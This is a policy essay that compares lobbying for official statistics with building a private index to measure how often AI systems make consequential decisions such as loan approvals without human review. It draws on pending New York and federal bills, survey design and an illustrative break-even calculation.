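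The obvious objection to official statistics is that they only describe delegation. Legislators have also acted on delegation without them. ABC News' *New York state government to monitor its use of AI* describes a law, signed in December 2024, that bars state agencies from letting software decide who gets unemployment benefits or child care assistance unless a person consistently monitors the system. Since 2018, EU law has restricted fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. Legislators who already dislike delegation evidently don't need statistics to act, and supporters of delegation might ignore the statistics.

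But a statistic could help show whether such laws work. An official who approves every benefit decision unread might count as monitoring the system, and New York would need some measure of officials' real authority to find out how common that is. Kim and colleagues also point to indices that have changed decisions, including the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of market concentration, which is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Ten equal firms score 1,000 and two equal firms score 5,000. The index only describes a market, and it became influential because American antitrust officials wrote it into their 1982 merger guidelines, with levels at which they would look harder at a deal.

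A statistic on AI delegation would probably only describe delegation unless a rule tied particular values to particular actions. Advocates can easily check for such rules before anyone collects data by asking possible users which values would lead them to act and what they would do. If no legislator, regulator or insurer can name such a value, critics are right that the statistic would only be descriptive.

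A delegation statistic would be easier to defend in one respect than the jobs data that Congress wants, because it would not have to show what AI caused. An opponent of compulsory reporting in New York, quoted by The Post-Journal (2026), asks how anyone would know that AI was responsible for a change in employment. He asks, for example, whether he has displaced a marketing worker if he uses ChatGPT to write an advertisement. Establishing whether a lender's decision on a loan took effect without a person does not require estimating what would have happened otherwise. Such an estimate is needed only to measure how the delegation affected borrowers.

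### Where official standing helps

The concentration index also counts against the claim that official figures are more persuasive. Academic economists devised it in the 1940s and 1950s, and it became influential when a regulator adopted the method. No statistical agency had to publish it as a series. A private measure of delegation might gain influence the same way.

The reply is that antitrust officials calculate the index themselves, often from documents they can compel companies to provide. Users of a private delegation index would have to trust its makers, which would be a serious obstacle in legislation that costs somebody money. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports on a bill from Senator Ron Wyden that would double unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps. Congress seems very unlikely to tie such payments to an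 estimate from a charity or a payments company.

So the premise looks right for legislators and for regulators who expect to be sued, but weak for insurers, laboratories and researchers, who will use whichever source has the most detail.

Whether an official figure can arrive in time depends mostly on how fast delegation grows. In the nine-month case described earlier, a yearly survey left about 11 months to respond, assuming the agency had already agreed to ask the question. Advocates of lobbying can answer that industries won't all change at the same time. If delegation becomes hard to reverse in lending in 2029 and hospitals are five years behind, a figure that comes too late for lenders would still be early for hospitals. This is a decent answer, but it won't satisfy someone who worries mainly about the industries that change first.

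### A crowded campaign for other data

A new advocate would join many others already pushing for better data on AI. Besides the senators' letter and the bills already mentioned, Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) covers a Senate hearing in July on the bill from Senators Banks and Hickenlooper. The bill would add questions about AI to federal surveys, create a research hub in the Labor Department and make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. Think tanks are also working on the subject. Monroe's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026), written for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, maps the existing federal sources.

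The most detailed request is the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026), which includes 32 draft questions for two household surveys. The questions cover how often people use generative AI, how many hours it saves them, what their employer thinks of it and whether their team has shrunk. None is about who makes decisions. The closest is an item on AI systems that attempt multi-step computer projects independently, in a list of tools people may have used.

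This may mean that delegation is neglected and the first serious request would count for a lot. It may also mean that nobody asks because nobody wants the number, and that the jobs campaign will fill whatever space the agencies have. The Census Bureau gave heavy demand as a reason for its AI questions, which favours the second reading. A rival list of 18 questions would probably fail, and persuading the jobs campaign to add one question to its own list has a better chance.

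A senator worried about careers and a researcher worried about disempowerment could both want to know whether junior loan officers still decide anything. Justin Heck, of the hiring advocacy group Opportunity@Work, told the Senate panel that a company that automates the demanding parts of jobs may be dismantling the pipeline that produces its future supervisors and managers. They are also the people who would take decisions back from AI. Another witness, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, said that measurement systems should be "resilient across several possible futures". Data on jobs alone would miss a future in which the lender keeps its staff but they no longer make the decisions.

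A jobs campaign has already produced something close to a delegation question. New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) describes a bill, backed by the AFL-CIO, the Communications Workers and the Teamsters, under which employers would report on human oversight of their AI systems as well as on displaced workers. The state legislature had passed the bill by August 2026, and its sponsors were urging the governor to sign it. Such alliances carry a risk because the unions' priority is employment, so they might give up oversight first in a compromise.

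Advocates should also take credit only for the difference they make. If the Census Bureau has a 10% chance of asking about delegation anyway, and a campaign raises that to 30%, the campaign has added 20 percentage points.

### What else the effort could do

People who are already convinced that delegation is dangerous could skip the statistic and campaign for safeguards. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions, and that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. A regulator could turn that assessment into a drill by requiring lenders to switch off their AI system for a week each year and let staff decide on loans. The drill would keep staff in practice, and the number of loans they processed would itself be a statistic. The analyst could draft this rule instead of spending eighteen months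 lobbying for a survey question.

But lenders would object to the cost and ask for evidence that enough of them delegate to justify it. A campaign for safeguards may therefore need the number anyway. The number is also more useful to people who are unsure whether delegation is harmful, since their next step depends on what it shows.

One anonymous expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues wrote that "pragmatic, low-cost controls seldom address" gradual disempowerment, and a survey question is cheaper and weaker than most controls. Yet the same expert estimated that pragmatic mitigations would halve the chance of catastrophe, from 10% with business as usual to 5%. These are one person's guesses. Still, the claim that lobbying for a statistic is the best use of the effort seems the least secure of the five premises, because there are many alternatives and almost nobody has compared them.

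### The case for building first

Research groups can move faster than agencies, but only once a funder has decided to ask the questions. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses the Real-Time Population Survey, an academic survey of workers that has run since 2020. The survey added questions on generative AI in August 2024, eleven months after the Census Bureau began asking firms about AI, though the subjects of the two surveys differ a little.

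The better argument for building first is that a research group can find out cheaply which questions work. It could test each of four wordings on a separate group of 500 managers. If 5% of one group said their firms delegate "without approval" and 9% of another said theirs delegate "without review", the gap would be about 2.5 standard errors, enough to be fairly sure that managers read the phrases differently. At the earlier guess of $100 per interview, the test would cost $200,000.

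With the permission of 50 lenders, the group could then compare what managers say about checking with software records of how long their staff take to approve each loan. If managers say that staff check every recommendation, but the records show approvals every four seconds, the question doesn't get accurate answers. Lenders with something to hide would refuse to take part, so the test would make a bad question look better than it is. But a question that failed even among willing lenders would also fail on a national form.

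A tested questionnaire seems to have helped with official measures of crime and hunger. It could also work against adoption, because the Paperwork Reduction Act makes agencies certify that a new survey does not needlessly duplicate information they can already get, and an official looking for cuts could point to the index. The advocates would have a good answer, because a panel of a few thousand firms can't produce reliable figures for each state and industry.

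Access is a harder problem, since an AI company can stop sharing its logs at any time. Researchers also tend to measure what they can reach. Sharma and colleagues, for example, say they are interested in every form of disempowerment but focused on one aspect of individual empowerment that was tractable to study. Measures based on chat logs can also be too coarse. Bick and colleagues found that they tend to sort conversations into generic activities that span many occupations, so a delegation index built that way might record that an AI "evaluated an application" without distinguishing a mortgage application from one for a library card.

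Funding could also run out. The work by Bick and colleagues drew on money from the Walmart Foundation, an institute at Harvard Business School, and a joint grant from Equitable Growth and the Russell Sage Foundation. That is a healthy mix for a paper, but relying on it would be risky for a series that has to last twenty years.

Finally, several groups might build conflicting indices. If one counts decisions made without approval, another counts those made without review and a third counts those that nobody can override, lobbyists will quote whichever suits them. Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, asked the Senate panel for standard definitions for this reason. The builders could reduce the damage by putting one identical question in every survey. Some rivalry would also help, because if three differently built indices showed different levels of delegation but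 similar growth, together they would be better evidence than any of them alone.

### What researchers and funders say about measurement

Researchers who write about gradual disempowerment mostly favour measuring it, but they disagree about when to start. Moon and Boudreaux would start now, though they point out that no widely accepted metrics exist.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, after which long-running studies might detect it before its worst effects. *I started with a workplace question*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for indicators of how often AI shapes consequential decisions and how much influence people keep, but puts research on how individuals come to depend on AI first. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests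 using interviews to help interpret adoption metrics.

Kim and colleagues make a moral case for an index. They argue that people cannot hold powerful actors to account until somebody has documented those actors' power, and that a measure of power gives people something to contest. They also cite an official handbook on composite indicators, which warns that a badly built index can mislead policymakers and hide failures.

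These positions support building first somewhat more than lobbying first, since anyone who thinks the concept is unsettled should want to settle it before it goes on 1.2 million forms. But none of these works seems to compare the two routes directly. The Foundation for American Innovation comes closer, though it is writing about jobs. It calls consistency over time "arguably the most important reason to invest in federal data collection now", and expects company data and academic surveys to fill the gaps.

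The funder Equitable Growth has in effect backed both routes for jobs data. It helped pay for the survey that Bick and colleagues used, and it published Monroe's guide to federal sources. No large funder of AI safety work appears to have published a position on official statistics about delegation.

### A break-even calculation

The probabilities in this calculation are illustrative. For either route, the chance of prompting action is the chance that the figure exists, times the chance that it is then in time, times the chance that somebody acts on it. Suppose the official figure has a 30% chance of existing and a 40% chance of being in time, against 90% and 80% for an index. The chance of having a figure when it is needed is then

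official: 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12

index: 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72.

The index is six times as likely as an official figure to be available in time. At equal cost, lobbying first can therefore match building first only if a timely official figure is at least six times as likely to prompt action as a timely index. If the index had a 3% chance of prompting a legislature to act, the official figure would need an 18% chance, which is conceivable. If the index had a 20% chance of prompting an insurer to act, the official figure would need a 120% chance, which is impossible. On these numbers, building first is the better choice whenever a timely index has more than a one-in-six chance of prompting action.

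The factor of six depends on the inputs. It would fall to three if delegation grew so slowly that both figures were certain to arrive in time. It would rise to nine if the agency had a 10% chance of asking the question without any campaign, because lobbying would then add only 20 percentage points.

Costs are unlikely to be equal, either. The earlier guesses were $225,000 for a lobbying campaign and $2 million for a year of a quarterly panel. At those costs, and with the original 30% chance that lobbying succeeds, lobbying would do better per dollar even if the official figure were only 0.7 times as likely to prompt action as the index. If the chance of success were one in five, as also guessed earlier, the official figure would have to be about as likely to prompt action as the index for lobbying to match the panel. If the chance were 30% but the alternative were a single $350,000 survey,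 the official figure would have to be 3.9 times as likely to prompt action.

This comparison makes lobbying look better than it is, because a funder with $2 million can't usefully run nine campaigns for the same question. It does suggest that small and large donors should choose differently, since someone with $200,000 can't afford the panel.

An index might also lead to an official figure later. Let r be how many times likelier an official figure is to prompt action than an index, and let x be the chance that an official figure follows the index and is in time. At equal cost, and ignoring cases in which both figures would have prompted the same action, lobbying first is better only if

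0.12r > 0.72 + xr, or r > 0.72 / (0.12 − x).

| After the index is built | Official figure exists | In time if it exists | x | Lobbying first wins if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No official figure follows | 0% | – | 0 | 6 |
| Adoption is as likely as before, but later | 30% | 20% | 0.06 | 12 |
| Adoption is likelier, but later | 40% | 20% | 0.08 | 18 |
| Adoption is much likelier and only a little later | 50% | 25% | 0.125 | Never |

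In the last row, building first gives a better chance of a timely official figure than lobbying first does, and it also produces an index. The choice therefore depends mainly on how much building the index delays the official figure. The delay need not be long, since somebody can write to the Census Bureau while others collect data for the index.

### Harm from an early official figure

In the calculation, a figure does no harm if nobody acts on it, but a misleading figure can stop people from acting. In February 2020, American health officials mostly limited coronavirus testing to people who had been to China or near a known case. On 26 February, President Trump pointed to a count of 15 cases and said it would soon be close to zero. The virus was already spreading among untested people.

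A delegation survey could go wrong in much the same way. Suppose 12% of lenders delegate their loan decisions, but at two thirds of those, staff approve every loan without reading the file. If the survey counted only lenders where no person approves each loan, it would report 4%. Legislators who had planned to act at 10% would not act, and a private index that reported 12% would look alarmist beside the official number. The 4% might still be useful as a baseline if the survey always missed the same proportion. That proportion would probably rise each year, because staff read less as they come to trust the system, so the survey would understate growth too.

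An agency could guard against this by publishing a range. If another 15% of lenders said they didn't know how often staff read the files, the agency could report a headline figure of "between 4% and 19%". A range is less satisfying than a single number, but it is much harder to quote as proof that nothing is happening.

The other danger is that a poor definition becomes permanent. In the 1960s Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the Social Security Administration, set American poverty lines at three times the cost of a basic food budget, because families then spent about a third of their income on food. The government made a version of her measure official in 1969. Food now takes a much smaller share of family budgets, but the official line is still hers, adjusted for prices. The Census Bureau has published a better measure since 2011, but it hasn't replaced the official one.

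Poverty lines are hard to change partly because benefit rules refer to them. No such rules depended on the BTOS question about AI use, and the Census Bureau changed it after about two years. A crude question about delegation is therefore a moderate risk on an experimental survey, but a serious one if a legislature immediately bases a law on it. An official figure should probably have no automatic legal consequences in its early years, even though such consequences are part of its appeal.

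Wording can also lower the risk. The Foundation for American Innovation wants official data mainly for consistency, but it concedes that its definition of generative AI, which names products such as ChatGPT and Claude, may need updating. A delegation question could avoid naming the technology by asking, "Last month, did any computer system approve or refuse a loan without a person deciding?" This question would still work if new products appeared or the official names for AI changed. It would also count simple rule-based programs, so a follow-up question would have to separate them from AI.

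### Combining the two

Several strategies would get some of the benefits of both routes, at very different prices.

The makers of an index could build it to official standards by using the Census Bureau's industries and size groups. They could also copy the BTOS question on AI use to see how unusual their sample is. Suppose 60% of the firms in their sample use AI and a tenth of those delegate, so 6% of the sample delegates. If BTOS puts AI use at 25%, the makers can reweight their figure to 2.5%. The reweighting assumes that AI users in the sample resemble AI users elsewhere, which may be wrong, but it removes the most obvious distortion. Using official categories and questions would also make the index easy for an agency to take over.

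**Comments on open notices.** A good letter might take an analyst a week, or about $2,900 at the salary assumed earlier. Even with only a 1% chance of success, the expected cost would be $290,000 per adopted question, roughly a quarter of the estimate for a full campaign. But there may be little time left to influence NLSY27, the new survey of teenagers. The Foundation for American Innovation noted in June that the questionnaire was already being designed and that pretests would take place this year.

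Sponsored supplements cost more, but a sponsor who pays for a block of questions has a strong say in what they cover. A banking regulator could use the answers to plan inspections.

The Warner–Budd bill, the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would let AI companies and their larger customers give the Labor Department aggregated records of how people use AI. The department would publish the pooled data, which could cover several companies' customers. The bill lists tasks, places, age groups and trends, but not whether a person approved the output. This omission is unsurprising, since Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) quotes Senator Budd on sharing data about productivity. Adding approvals to the list would be a small amendment.

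The pool would still have gaps. Participation is voluntary, and agencies could not hold a refusal against a company. The bill excludes narrow systems, such as a bank's credit-scoring model, and anything that a customer's contract keeps confidential. The data would be at least 91 days old, which is tolerable. A worse problem is that the department could not reveal which company supplied which data. If a company whose customers delegate heavily dropped out, the published share would fall, and outsiders might mistake that for a real decline in delegation.

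Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) describes a federal bill that would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related job data to the Labor Department. The New York bill goes further on delegation. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) covers every listed company doing business in the state and every business with more than fifty employees. Each would have to report by 1 March on the previous calendar year, including "any human oversight" of its AI. Those that failed to report would have 90 days to comply before facing fines of up to $500 a day.

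Making reporting compulsory would solve the problem of low response rates, but not the problem of the lender whose staff approve loans without reading them. It would also be slow. The state labour department would have 120 days to publish its analysis, so a lender that delegated its decisions to AI in January 2027 would first appear in published statistics around the end of June 2028. The bill exempts small businesses, and it requires the department to publish information on employment, objectives and implementation, but not on oversight.

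The most useful provision may be the one that requires the department to design standard forms and lets it add requirements. If the bill becomes law, a few officials in Albany will decide what "human oversight" means for thousands of companies, and a group with a tested questionnaire could offer it to them. If the governor vetoes it, another option is the one favoured by the opponent quoted by The Post-Journal, who thinks the labour department should run a survey instead.
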